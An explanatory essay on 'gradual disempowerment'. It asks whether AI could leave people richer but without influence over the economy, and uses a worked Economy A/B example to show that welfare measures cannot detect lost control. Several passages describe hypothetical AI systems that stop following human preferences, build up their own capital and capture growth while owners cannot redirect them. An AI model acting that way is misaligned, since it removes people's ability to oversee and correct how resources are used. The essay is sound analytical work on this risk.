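# Measuring Economic Disempowerment by Welfare or by Human Influence

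## Getting richer while losing influence

Economic disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to affect what an economy produces and where its resources go. It usually accompanies poverty. A worker who loses a job, or a farmer who loses land, loses both income and bargaining power. Since early 2025, researchers have debated whether advanced AI could separate the two, so that people grow richer while the economy stops responding to them. Economists and governments might not detect this from the figures they normally use, because output, income and consumption measure what people get, not whether they could have had something else.

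The claim behind the debate comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, posted in January 2025 with Raymond Douglas and four other co-authors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) published a version at a machine learning conference that July. Earlier discussions of losing control to AI had mostly imagined an abrupt takeover by systems that turn against their makers. *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that people could lose control without a takeover or hostile AI, through many individually sensible decisions to hand work over. By October 2026 the idea had reached general news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. It remains hypothetical, and as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out, the paper offers no evidence of a society-wide loss of control and gives neither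 a probability nor a timetable.

### Consumption, welfare and influence

Consumption is the goods and services people use up to satisfy their wants, such as the bread a family eats. The oven a baker buys is investment, because it is used to produce other goods.

Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how far they satisfy a person's preferences. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 50, 7 and 1. A welfare measure is any figure meant to measure how well off people are. Household spending per head is a crude example, and a weighted sum of everyone's utilities is a more elaborate one.

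Consumer sovereignty combines two linked claims. The first is that buyers' choices direct what firms produce. When shoppers buy oat milk instead of cow's milk, the supermarket orders more oat milk, and in time farmers plant more oats. The second is that each buyer is the best judge of their own welfare. Where both claims hold, consumption is a fair guide to how well people live and also a sign that they direct production, so there is little reason to measure welfare and influence separately.

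Influence is how much the economy would change if people wanted and chose something else. It is harder to observe in data than consumption because it concerns things that did not happen. Suppose a hotel guest likes a room at 21 degrees and arrives to find it at 21 degrees. The guest has influence over the temperature if the dial on the wall works, but none if the hotel has disconnected it, even though the room is equally warm in both cases. The essay *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* similarly defines disempowerment as a loss of causal influence over decisions, infrastructure and the future course of the systems people live in.

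### Why economies have served people so far

Economies produce much that nobody wants, such as pollution, but on the whole they have made people richer and longer-lived. Kulveit and his co-authors give two reasons for this.

The obvious way people influence the economy is by deliberately acting to get a different outcome. They buy one product instead of another, change jobs, strike, move their savings, and vote for governments that tax and regulate.

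The other route is the economy's dependence on human labour, which benefits people even when nobody is trying to steer anything. A firm that needs staff has to pay them enough to turn up, and they spend their wages on food, housing and holidays, which gives other firms a reason to supply those things. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy and educated. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, said in a January 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

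AI most directly threatens the economy's dependence on human labour. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, works out the long-run consequences of artificial general intelligence, which he takes to mean that computing power can do all economically valuable work. In his analysis, wages settle above zero, at the value of the computing resources needed to reproduce a person's work. But output keeps growing as computing power grows, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. People could still earn wages, even though output would barely fall if they stopped working.

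Many economists would object that there is no fixed number of jobs for machines to take. Duvenaud accepts this, and he accepts the argument from comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, so in theory there is always some wage at which hiring a person is profitable. He replies that employing people has drawbacks besides wages. They are unreliable compared with a good machine, and once a better alternative exists, letting a human surgeon operate will look as reckless as letting a visiting child do it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that a person working among fast AI systems could have negative value, since the systems would have to wait for the person and then correct the errors. A firm that keeps its staff out of loyalty also loses ground to a rival that does not, and investors lose their reason to put money into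 educating people.

People would also lose some of the influence they have through deliberate choices, because much of it comes from others depending on them. A strike hurts only an employer who needs the strikers, and a boycott works badly on firms that sell mainly to other firms rather than to households. Voting has no such direct link to work, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power shapes political decisions and culture, so a shift in who or what generates income would affect those too.

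All this could happen even if AI systems do what their operators ask. Duvenaud describes the likely result as "growth for growth's sake". Each firm tells its systems to raise returns, the systems comply, and together they may produce an economy that mostly builds more of itself. He gives clickbait as a small present-day example. Viewers regret the hours they spend on it, and its producers know what they are making, but a producer who switches to long educational videos loses the audience. Giving every producer an obedient AI system would not change that incentive.

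The argument is disputed. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who works on the risks of advanced AI, calls the economic part unconvincing as stated because some people will still own capital and draw a large income from it. Evidence from workplaces is still largely inconclusive. EconoTimes cites an April 2026 report by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on more than 20 companies, in which workers were spending more time supervising automated systems and less time running processes by hand. This could mean that people are keeping control or losing it, since a supervisor may or may not be able to change what the system does.

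### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In absolute disempowerment, people lose so much command over resources that they struggle to meet basic needs. Few would dispute that this is bad, and any sensible welfare measure would show it. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence over the economy but keep or increase their wealth, so welfare figures may still look excellent.

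The economics paper *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scenario roughly like this. AI systems whose decisions no longer follow human preferences build up their own machinery and buildings while respecting human property. Growth accelerates, but the AI systems capture all of the extra growth, and the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Within the human part of the economy, life might go on much as before, and inequality might even be fairly limited.

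Kulveit and his co-authors consider losing influence a loss even if nobody's quality of life has fallen, because of its effect on the future. People who cannot redirect an economy cannot decide what its output is for, however large it becomes. If they can never regain that ability, they also lose whatever they might have done with it. This is why Kulveit and his co-authors speak of an existential catastrophe, a term that in this literature covers the permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction.

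They also give a more practical reason. Human life uses land, energy and food on a globally significant scale. People whose work nobody needs, and whose wishes no longer influence decisions, have little means of defending their claim to those resources if a more profitable use for them appears. Relative disempowerment could then become absolute. Someone who cares only about living standards can take this warning seriously and still deny that losing influence is bad in itself. The two reasons are easy to confuse, and much of the disagreement depends on distinguishing them.

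Delegating decisions is not enough for disempowerment of either kind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which civilisation could fail, notes that people routinely delegate while keeping the means to change the goals, the rules and the delegate's authority. It defines disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People could still hold formal authority at that point. The analysis acknowledges that any such assessment involves value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

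### Economy A and Economy B

With a numerical example, we can hold prosperity fixed and vary only influence. Suppose an economy of a hundred people produces 100 units a year, and the people choose to consume 70 and invest 30. Some decades later, output is 2,000 units a year and the population is still a hundred. The people now consume 350 units, and AI-run firms spend the other 1,650 on computing and machines. The hundred people own all the shares in those firms.

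In Economy A the owners could stop that spending or redirect it. In Economy B they could not.

| | Earlier economy | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Consumption | 70 | 350 | 350 |
| Investment | 30 | 1,650 | 1,650 |
| Consumption per person | 0.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Consumption as a share of output | 70% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Could the owners stop or redirect the investment? | Yes | Yes | No |

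If the hundred people decided they had enough machines and voted as shareholders to spend 300 of the 1,650 on hospitals and parks, the firms in Economy A would change their plans and build them. The firms in Economy B would keep buying computers. If the shareholders never passed such a resolution, because they were content or because it didn't occur to them, the two economies' accounts would be identical every year.

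The example deliberately favours the optimists' case. People legally own everything, unlike in the dual economy of people and AI systems, and they consume five times as much as before. The example also shows why a shrinking share of the economy is poor evidence of lost influence. Consumption falls from 70 to 17.5 per cent of output in both cases, but the people in Economy A can take back the rest whenever they want. AI's share of output, one of the indicators Kulveit and his co-authors propose to track, would also be the same in both economies.

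Real cases will be less clear-cut. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an introductory profile of the problem, describes a hypothetical company board that overrules its AI systems' strategy and sees the share price collapse, and government officials who no longer understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them successfully. The officials are close to Economy B. The board is somewhere in between, because it can redirect the spending, but the losses may stop it from ever trying. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows for such cases by placing human influence on a scale from 0 to 1. Human influence over the 1,650 is near one end of that scale in Economy A and near the other in Economy B. This is artificial, but it means that any difference in value between the two economies has to come from influence.

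One possible answer is that Economy B loses nothing of value as long as consumption keeps rising. Its inhabitants live as well as those of Economy A, and power they never exercised would not make them better fed or housed. Matthew Barnett made a historical case for this view in a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment* the day it appeared. He wrote that the aristocracy lost relative power as a result of the industrial revolution, but that individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse for it, because one group's gain need not be another's loss. Barnett also argued that AI systems may have interests that deserve moral weight, but the defence of Economy B does not depend on that claim. Even 80,000 Hours, which considers the problem potentially very important, allows that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under the management of benevolent machines.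 Its concern is that people might hand over control without meaning to, and in a way few of them would endorse.

The opposing answer is that the people of Economy B have lost something that welfare measures miss, because those measures are based on what people receive, which is the same in both economies. The blog No Set Gauge, quoted in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, compares such a society to a much richer and more static Norway, with income from AI instead of oil. In that society everyone has a great standard of living, but the only outlets for ambition are local politics and the games of one's own social circle. People without a lot of capital have no chance of affecting the wider world, and perhaps even people with it have none. All hundred people in Economy B own capital, but they still have no say over the 1,650.

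## Calculating what consumption and utility measures report

Economists have many welfare measures, and the more elaborate ones correct faults in the simpler ones. All of them would show that Economy A and Economy B are large improvements on the earlier economy of a hundred people, but none would distinguish A from B.

### From GDP to lifetime welfare

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a period, minus the inputs that firms use up along the way. Measured by spending,

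GDP = C + I + G + X − M

where C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Statistical offices put it together from business surveys, household surveys, tax records and customs data. The running example leaves out government and trade, so GDP is 70 + 30 = 100 in the earlier economy and 350 + 1,650 = 2,000 in both later ones. It rises twentyfold.

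*Counting What Counts* (2026), a report to the UN Secretary-General by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, repeats a warning from Simon Kuznets, an architect of national accounting, that a nation's income is a poor guide to its welfare. The 1,650 units illustrate the problem, because GDP would be the same if the machines only ever made more machines. Including investment is still reasonable, since it usually raises later consumption.

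Household consumption per person excludes the machines. It is C, adjusted for inflation, divided by the population, so calculating it requires household spending, a price index and the population size. In the running example, it rises fivefold, from 0.7 to 3.5. It also excludes much of what people use without paying, such as state schooling and free online services.

A price index is also only a rough guide to how much better off a change leaves someone, because people buy different things when prices move. Equivalent variation deals with this. It is the payment that would make someone as well off as the change does, if the change never happened and prices stayed as they were. Write e(p, u) for the least a person must spend to reach utility u at prices p, with 0 for the situation before the change and 1 for the situation after it. Then

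EV = e(p₀, u₁) − e(p₀, u₀)

If a unit of consumption always costs 1, each person in the example would need an extra 3.5 − 0.7 = 2.8 units, or 280 for all hundred. The answer is the same for any utility numbers that rank 3.5 units above 0.7. Real cases are harder because nobody observes e directly. Economists estimate it from how purchases respond to prices and incomes. For a new product, they also have to estimate the price at which nobody would have bought it, and those estimates can be unreliable. Competition authorities use a closely related measure when they assess whether a merger would harm consumers.

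Adding up everyone's equivalent variation treats a unit as worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. A social welfare function lets the analyst reject that. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum of utilities,

W = ω₁u₁ + ω₂u₂ + … + ωₙuₙ

where uᵢ is person i's utility and ωᵢ is the weight the analyst gives that person. It needs data on each person's consumption and not only the average. It also needs a utility scale on which the gaps between numbers mean something, which is more than a ranking of tea over coffee provides. A common choice is the natural logarithm of consumption. On that scale every doubling adds the same amount, so an extra unit matters more to someone who has little.

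With logarithmic utility, each person gains ln 3.5 − ln 0.7 = ln 5, or about 1.61. If everyone has a weight of 1, W rises by 161. The result now depends on how consumption is distributed. If half the people consumed 1 unit and the other half 6, average consumption would still be 3.5, but the average gain would fall to 1.25, the same as if everyone consumed 2.45.

Charles Jones and Peter Klenow, economists at Stanford, went further in their 2016 paper *Beyond GDP?* They combined consumption with leisure, life expectancy and inequality, and expressed the result as an amount of consumption. In the simplest version of their index, a year of life is worth

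u = b + ln c + v(l) − ½σ²

Here c is average consumption, v(l) is the value of leisure, σ is the spread of (log) consumption across people, and b is a constant for the value of being alive. Lifetime welfare is u multiplied by life expectancy T. The index λ is the factor by which everyone's consumption in the first economy would have to change to make life there as good as in the second:

ln λ = (T₁/T₀) × u₁ − u₀

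The calculation needs life tables, working hours, surveys of household consumption, and an estimate of b, which economists usually base on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Western Europe was considerably closer to the United States on this index than on GDP per person, because Europeans lived longer, worked less and consumed more equally.

If lifespans, leisure and inequality don't change in the running example, λ is 5. If people also live to 88 instead of 80, and b is 5, then ln λ is about 2.23 and λ is about 9.3. Extra leisure would raise λ further, possibly by a lot in an economy where machines do the work. But people in Economy B would enjoy the longer lives and free time just as much as people in Economy A.

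| Measure | Main data it needs | Change in Economy A | Change in Economy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Spending on final goods | 20 times | 20 times |
| Consumption per person | Household spending, prices, population | 5 times | 5 times |
| Equivalent variation | How purchases respond to prices and incomes | +2.8 units each | +2.8 units each |
| Social welfare function (logarithmic) | Each person's consumption, and a set of weights | +1.61 each | +1.61 each |
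| Jones and Klenow's index (other things equal) | Also lifespans, leisure and inequality | 5 times | 5 times |

### Why Economies A and B must score the same

A cleverer formula would not help, as a short proof shows. Describe each economy by a rule g that turns what people want, w, into what happens. Let w₀ be the case where the hundred people are content with the investment, and w₁ the case where they want to move 300 units of it to something else. In the first case both economies produce the same outcome, which we can call x:

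g_A(w₀) = g_B(w₀) = x

In the second case the outcomes differ, because only the firms in Economy A change their plans. Now take any measure F that uses nothing except the actual outcome. While people are content,

F(g_A(w₀)) = F(x) = F(g_B(w₀))

so the two scores are equal. F can be as elaborate as anyone likes. It can include each person's consumption in every year, their leisure, their health and the length of their lives. Influence depends on the difference between g(w₁) and g(w₀), and x contains only one of those two outcomes. In the same way, a single point on a graph doesn't reveal the slope of the line through it.

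The two economies' scores can differ once people want something else. Suppose the owners decide to take 300 of the 1,650 as dividends and spend it on themselves. In Economy A, consumption per person rises to 6.5, and the gain over the earlier economy rises from 1.61 to 2.23. In Economy B, consumption stays at 3.5 and the gain at 1.61. A statistician could not use this difference to test for lost influence, because there is only one real economy to observe. In Economy B, the statistician would see consumption of 3.5 and could not tell whether people had wanted 6.5. Finding out would require a record of what the owners decided, such as the minutes of the shareholders' meeting.

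The hospitals and parks would take even longer to affect these measures. National accounts treat a new hospital as investment, so moving 300 units from computers to hospital buildings leaves both GDP and household consumption unchanged. Welfare measures would reflect the change only when the hospitals treated patients.

One way to get around the proof is to measure options as well as outcomes. *Human Needs, Consumerism, and Welfare*, by Fellner and Göhmann, sets out the economist Amartya Sen's version of this, in which welfare includes the real opportunities open to a person as well as what the person ends up with. A complete list of opportunities would be longer in Economy A, but it couldn't be drawn from spending data. In its notes on household statistics, the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes consumption spending as evidence of "realised" conditions rather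 than possibilities. Another way is to include influence in the utility function, which requires deciding how much influence is worth.

An analyst could also forecast that people will one day want to redirect the investment, and therefore give Economy A a higher expected score. This is sensible and consistent with ordinary welfare economics. However, the difference would come from the forecast and from knowing who can redirect what, neither of which is in the consumption figures.

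People who care only about living standards can accept the proof and still think the equal score is correct, because nobody in Economy B lives any worse. The proof rules out the argument that people must still be in control because every welfare measure has gone up, but it doesn't settle whether living standards are all that matters.

### The first welfare theorem and control

The best-known theoretical case for trusting markets is the first welfare theorem. In a competitive equilibrium, each consumer buys the best bundle they can afford, each firm chooses the most profitable plan, everyone takes prices as given, and supply equals demand. Suppose also that people would always prefer a little more of something, there is a market for everything they care about, and nobody's choices affect others except through prices. Then the equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible change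 could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

To prove this, suppose a feasible alternative would make one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, that person's new bundle must cost more than their income, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least their income, since otherwise they could have afforded something slightly better. Together, the new bundles cost more than everybody's combined income, which is the value of the resources people started with plus the profits of all firms. But firms already make the largest profits they can at those prices, so no feasible plan can be worth more than that income, and the alternative cannot exist.

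The theorem supports part of the idea of consumer sovereignty. When its conditions hold, people who each look after their own interests reach an outcome where no other pattern of production would make everyone better off. Consumers' own preferences define what counts as "better off".

The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about who the consumers are or how much each of them can buy. If AI systems counted as consumers and owned 99 per cent of the wealth, an equilibrium that served mostly them would still be efficient. Efficiency also doesn't require that any one person can affect anything. In fact, the theorem assumes that buyers take prices as given, which means that no buyer is large enough to move them.

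The theorem also assumes that owners control their income. Its firms pay their profits to shareholders, who spend the money as they choose, and the firms have no purchases of their own to protect. Economy B does not meet this assumption. If the hundred people wanted to consume 300 more units and the firms kept buying computers, the outcome would be inefficient, because shifting the 300 units would make people better off and harm no one else. The same outcome could be efficient if the people were content with what they had. Economy B is therefore efficient only as long as people want what the firms are already doing. The theorem would have to be amended if people also valued influence itself.

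### Who counts as a consumer

All these calculations assume that the consumers are people. National accounts build the same assumption into their definitions. Under the System of National Accounts, the international standard, only households, governments and non-profit bodies that serve households can have final consumption. When a company buys a server that will last several years, statisticians record the purchase as investment. They record electricity or rented computing time that the company uses up within the year as intermediate consumption, which they subtract when calculating GDP to avoid counting the same production twice.

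The rule makes sense while firms are only a means of supplying people. It becomes doubtful if an AI system owns assets and spends on its own goals. The system's purchases might then resemble a family's spending on food more than a baker's spending on an oven. The accounts would not show the change, because the buyer would still be a company. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP notes that countries are due to implement a 2025 revision of the rulebook by 2030, and that the revision puts more emphasis on well-being and sustainability. But the revision still reserves final consumption for the same three groups.

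The treatment of the 1,650 units makes a large difference to the figures, even though no machine moves:

| How statisticians treat the 1,650 | Consumption | Investment | GDP | Consumption per human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it is investment | 350 | 1,650 | 2,000 | 3.5 |
| 650 of it is intermediate use | 350 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 3.5 |
| All of it is consumption by AI systems | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 20 |

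In the last row, consumption is almost 29 times its level in the earlier economy. Dividing it by the human population and applying logarithmic utility would give a gain of 3.35 per person, about twice the true figure, although people would have received nothing extra. This error is a real risk if statisticians widen the definition of consumption but still divide by the human population.

Counting the AI systems in the population too would create a different problem, because a firm can run one copy of a system or thousands, and the average would depend on how copies are counted. With a hundred people and 900 systems, average consumption is 2 units. With 9,900 systems it is 0.2, which is less than people had to begin with. Publishing human consumption separately would be safer, whatever one believes about the moral status of AI systems.

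Statisticians might instead count a purchase as AI consumption only if it serves the AI system's own ends. The purchases in Economy A would then remain investment on behalf of the owners, while some of those in Economy B might become consumption, so the two sets of accounts would differ. But to apply this rule, statisticians would first have to determine whose ends the firms serve and who could change those ends. The accounts would then reflect a judgement about control that the statisticians had already made, so they couldn't serve as independent evidence of who has control.

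### Whether wider dashboards include influence

Governments and international bodies have published broader measures of progress for decades. The most familiar is the Human Development Index (HDI) of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 Technical Notes* (2025) define it as the geometric mean of three indices:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

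The Human Development Index measures health by life expectancy, education by years of schooling, and income by national income per head, and converts each to a scale from 0 to 1. The worked example in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2020 technical notes* (2020) uses a logarithmic scale for income, which runs from $100 to $75,000 a year. Sudan, with $3,829 a head, scores 0.55 on income and 0.51 overall.

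If a unit of output is worth $10,000, income per head in the running example rises from $10,000 to $200,000. The income index rises from 0.70 to its ceiling of 1. With health and education both at 0.9, the HDI rises from 0.83 to 0.93 in both Economy A and Economy B. Because the index uses national income, it treats the 1,650 units that people never consume as part of their income.

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. The report adds two measures concerning the natural world, a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and a pilot index of planetary hazards.

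Outside its main index, UNDP has collected evidence closer to the subject. In its 2023–24 report, it found that only about half the world's people felt they had a high degree of control over their own lives, and that 31 per cent felt they had a say in their government's decisions. It contrasted these figures with enormous gains in living standards. In a later survey on AI, UNDP asked people about their sense of agency now and in a future shaped by AI.

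The OECD's well-being dashboard has more than 80 indicators, and civic engagement is one of its 11 dimensions of current well-being. *How's Life? 2020* (OECD, 2020) describes civic engagement as whether people can and do take part in activities that let them shape their society, which is close to influence. The indicators are narrower than this description. One is voter turnout, which was around 69 per cent across member countries in 2016–19. Another is whether people feel they have a say in what the government does, and about one person in three did in the 2020 edition. The OECD now counts people as feeling they have a say if they answer 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10.

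These indicators are useful because a government that responds to voters can tax and regulate firms that ignore their shareholders, but they are weak evidence about influence over an economy. Turnout shows that people voted, but all hundred shareholders in Economy B could vote at every meeting without changing anything. The survey question measures how much influence people feel they have, and they can overestimate or underestimate it. Contented people in Economy B who had never tried to redirect the firms might rate their influence a 10, while distrustful people in Economy A might rate theirs a 2.

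The dashboard from the UN's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP is the newest of these. The group writes that concentrated wealth has become concentrated power and limits the voice of ordinary people. It also calls it short-sighted to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone. But none of its 31 proposed indicators measures people's influence over the economy. The closest are the share of people satisfied with their last experience of public services and the share with confidence in the civil service. Someone could be satisfied with an excellent service that they had no power to change. Also, only 18 per cent of countries have data on satisfaction with services.

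This is partly deliberate. The group's framework includes "enablers" of well-being, such as effective and inclusive governance, but it left them off the dashboard to keep the list to outcomes. It is easy to classify influence over an economy as an enabler, valued for its results, but anyone who thinks influence is valuable in itself would call it an outcome and want it on the list. The group also considered single headline figures, such as household income per head adjusted for inequality, but could not agree on one. That adjustment would not distinguish Economy A from Economy B, because incomes are equally distributed in both.

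By contrast, an earlier UN framework, *Valuing What Counts* (2023), named "wellbeing and agency" together as one of its three outcomes. It may still be possible to restore agency to the list, because member states began informal consultations on the expert group's proposals in May 2026 (United Nations, 2026), and the group recommends a standing panel to revise the indicators as technology changes how people live.

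## Checking whether spending and ownership still give control

No welfare measure can distinguish Economy A from Economy B, so finding out which one people live in requires looking at how they could change what happens. The hundred people in the example can spend their 350 units differently or use their shares to change what the firms do with the other 1,650. Economists worked out about a century ago how spending gives buyers control, but the dispute about AI is mostly over ownership.

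### Consumer sovereignty as a theory of control

In 1905 the American economist Frank Fetter wrote that every buyer helps to set the direction of industry, and that the market is "a democracy where every penny gives a right of vote". Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, traces this comparison through economists who used it between the wars. Sidney and Beatrice Webb had written of a dictatorship of the capitalist, and the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises used the comparison against them in *Socialism* (1922). He argued that capitalists take their orders from customers, because they lose money if they produce what customers don't want. Lionel Robbins, at the London School of Economics, likened the market to a continuous election with proportional representation.

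William Hutt, an English economist who taught in Cape Town, coined the term "consumer sovereignty", though much of the idea is already in Adam Smith, according to the encyclopedia article *Consumer Sovereignty*. In *Economists and the Public* (1936), Hutt wrote that consumers are sovereign when, as citizens, they have not handed political institutions the power they can exercise by buying or refusing to buy. A reviewer for *The Economic Journal* wrote that he couldn't understand the term. Hutt tried again in 1940, describing it as the control that free people exercise, through their choices, over those who look after the community's scarce resources.

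Hutt meant this as an ideal for judging economies and did not expect it to come about by itself. He wanted a strong state to stop cartels and trade unions from restricting competition. Fellner and Spash (2014) point out in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought* that he also wanted public education, progressive income taxes and heavy inheritance taxes, so that people would come to the market with more equal votes.

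Mises made a bolder claim, about how competitive markets actually work. In *Human Action* (1949), he wrote that business owners are at the helm but the consumer is the captain. In his view, owners run their factories on consumers' behalf, and consumers can dismiss them any day by shopping elsewhere. He also thought markets served minorities better than elections do, because bakeries will make special bread for the few customers on a diet, while people who vote for a losing candidate get nothing. The only exception he allowed to consumer control was monopoly pricing.

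Murray Rothbard, a follower of Mises, thought that even this went too far. In *The Concept of Consumers' Sovereignty*, he argued that producers are free to accept a lower income to do work they enjoy. Consumers decide what a producer can earn, but not how much the producer values the money. This qualification is small for a baker with rent to pay, but it matters much more for a firm that has little need of consumers' money.

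### How a change in demand reaches producers

Suppose a town buys 100 litres of oat milk and 100 litres of cow's milk a day. Each costs 2 units a litre to produce, including a normal return for the owners. At a price of P, the town buys

Q = a − 20P

litres, where a stands for how much people like the product. It starts at 140 for both, so both sell for 2. Then tastes change, and a rises to 160 for oat milk and falls to 120 for cow's milk.

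Prices move first, because nobody can change production overnight. Shops can sell all 100 litres of oat milk at 3 units a litre, but they have to cut the price of cow's milk to 1 to sell it all. Oat milk producers make an extra profit of 1 unit on every litre, and dairies lose 1. Oat milk producers therefore expand, and new firms join them. They offer farmers more for oats, and some farmers plough up pasture to grow them. Some dairies shrink or close. This continues until both prices are back at 2 and nobody gains by switching.

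| | Oat milk: price | Oat milk: litres | Cow's milk: price | Cow's milk: litres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change in taste | 2 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Just after it | 3 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| After firms have adjusted | 2 | 120 | 2 | 80 |

The town has switched a fifth of its dairy production to oat milk without anyone telling the farmers why. Mises stresses that only shops and other final sellers deal with consumers directly. These sellers pass consumers' orders on to their suppliers, because a shop that stocked what consumers didn't want would lose customers to its competitors.

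For this to work, producers must need the buyers' money, and other firms must be free to enter when an existing one ignores the buyers. In Economy B it would still work well for the 350 units that people consume, so if they wanted more oat milk, they would get it.

The other 1,650 units are sales from one firm to another. Mises would say that consumers control these too, since a machine is worth only what people will eventually pay for the things it helps to make, and a business can't keep spending money it doesn't recover from its customers. That describes a firm making ovens for bakeries well, but it fits less well when chip factories supply data centres that design better chip factories, and the firms pay each other out of their own revenue. If the hundred people stopped buying anything, the firms of Economy B would lose 17.5 per cent of their sales, compared with 70 per cent in the earlier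 economy. The firms could also hold out much longer than the people, because they could keep selling to each other after the people ran out of food.

### What purchases do not decide

Households that shop differently change what is in the 350 units, but not how output is divided between the 350 and the 1,650. In textbooks, households decide that division by saving, because a firm that wants a new machine has to borrow the money or sell shares, and savers can refuse. The firms in Economy B pay for machines out of their own profits and never need outside money, so savers have no chance to refuse.

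Purchases also don't fully determine who owns what, because people need money before they can vote with it. Mises answered that in a pure market economy people become rich by serving consumers well and stay rich only if they continue. Hutt's inheritance taxes suggest that he was less confident of this. Mises's answer also holds only if fortunes depend on sales to households, and the 1,650 units are a reason to doubt that they do.

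Shoppers also cannot change patent law through what they buy. Fellner and Spash emphasise that governments make and enforce the rules of every market, and that companies, unions and other interest groups lobby to change them. A rule that allowed AI systems to own property, or required a person to approve large investments, would affect the 1,650 far more than the hundred people could by choosing what to buy.

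Public goods are another gap. Suppose a park costs 300 units and each of the hundred people would give up 5 units to have it. The park is worth 500 units to them in total, so they should build it. But no one will pay 300 units alone for a benefit of 5, and if contributions are voluntary, everyone has a reason to let the others pay and still use the park. If they vote to contribute 3 units each, each person gains 2 units.

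The economist James Buchanan's 1954 comparison of the market with the ballot helps explain these gaps. A shopper who chooses bread gets it, whereas a voter may be outvoted. But shoppers take the general pattern of production as given and choose within it, while voters choose between overall outcomes for everybody. Buchanan also noted that people have unequal amounts of money to spend in the market but, ideally, equal votes at the ballot. How much an economy should invest is a choice between overall outcomes, so people need something like a ballot to make it. This could be a general election or a shareholders' meeting, though votes at a shareholders' meeting are as unequal as the shareholdings.

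### Power within competitive markets

In a 1972 lecture on consumer sovereignty, the economist Abba Lerner explained why his profession paid so little attention to power. "An economic transaction is a solved political problem," he said. A buyer and a seller want different things, but once they agree on a price and a court will enforce the deal, neither has any reason to give the other orders.

*Walrasian Economics in Retrospect* (Bowles and Gintis, 2000) replies that many transactions leave the problem unsolved, because no contract can cover everything that matters. An employer can buy eight hours of someone's time, but can't specify in a contract how hard the person must work and then prove in court whether they did. So the employer offers a job that is better than the worker's alternatives and threatens not to renew it. If keeping the job is worth v to the worker and losing it is worth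 z, the worker stands to lose v − z. With v at 100 and z at 70, that is 30, and the worker will do a good deal to keep the job.

Because employers offer more than the minimum, more people want jobs than can get them, and this gives employers power over the people they hire. If workers could all get equally good jobs elsewhere, v − z would be zero and the threat of firing them would have no force. Employers have this power even when many firms compete and none makes an unusual profit. Lenders have the same kind of power over borrowers. Rich people tend to be the employers and the lenders, so their wealth lets them give orders as well as buy things.

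Some economists deny that this is power. Palermo's review of the debate puts Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz at the opposite end from Bowles and Gintis. Alchian and Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer who fires a worker does no more than a customer who changes grocers. The comparison is weak when jobs are scarce, because a fired worker may not find another job, while a grocer who loses one customer still has the others.

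Bowles and Gintis's reasoning about people also has consequences for an automated economy. If nobody has a job, owners can no longer command workers by threatening to dismiss them, and an AI system may have nothing to lose from dismissal. Owners could instead rely on systems designed to follow their instructions, or replace a system that doesn't. Replacement works only if another system could run the firm about as well. Otherwise, the dismissal would hurt the owners more than the system.

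### The case that power stays with the owners of capital

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects to *Gradual Disempowerment* on the grounds that people would still receive all the income. If human wages disappear and AI systems don't earn wages either, then all income is a return on capital. People own the capital, so the human share of income would stay at 100 per cent. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people might own much capital, and that economic power could become extremely concentrated, but people would still hold it.

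Davidson also doesn't see why competition would turn AI systems into owners. Someone can compete well by letting AI systems run a business as profitably as possible, without ever checking on them, and still own the business and its profits.

If AI systems do earn wages, he expects those wages to fall towards the cost of running them. Say a copy costs 1 unit a year to run and earns 3. Building more chips and running more copies is then profitable, and the new copies compete for the same work until pay is close to 1. A system that earns 1 and spends 1 on computing has nothing left to save, or to spend on pulling production towards whatever it might want.

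A commenter objected that on this reasoning no company could ever grow, since competition pushes revenue down towards costs. But some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't reach the limit, but thought they might come close. The commenter also asked whether monkeys should have felt safe from people because people would multiply until they lived at subsistence level. Davidson answered that no part of the human economy is set up to supply monkeys, whereas the AI economy would have people as its customers. His answer depends on whether people keep receiving the income and firms keep wanting it.

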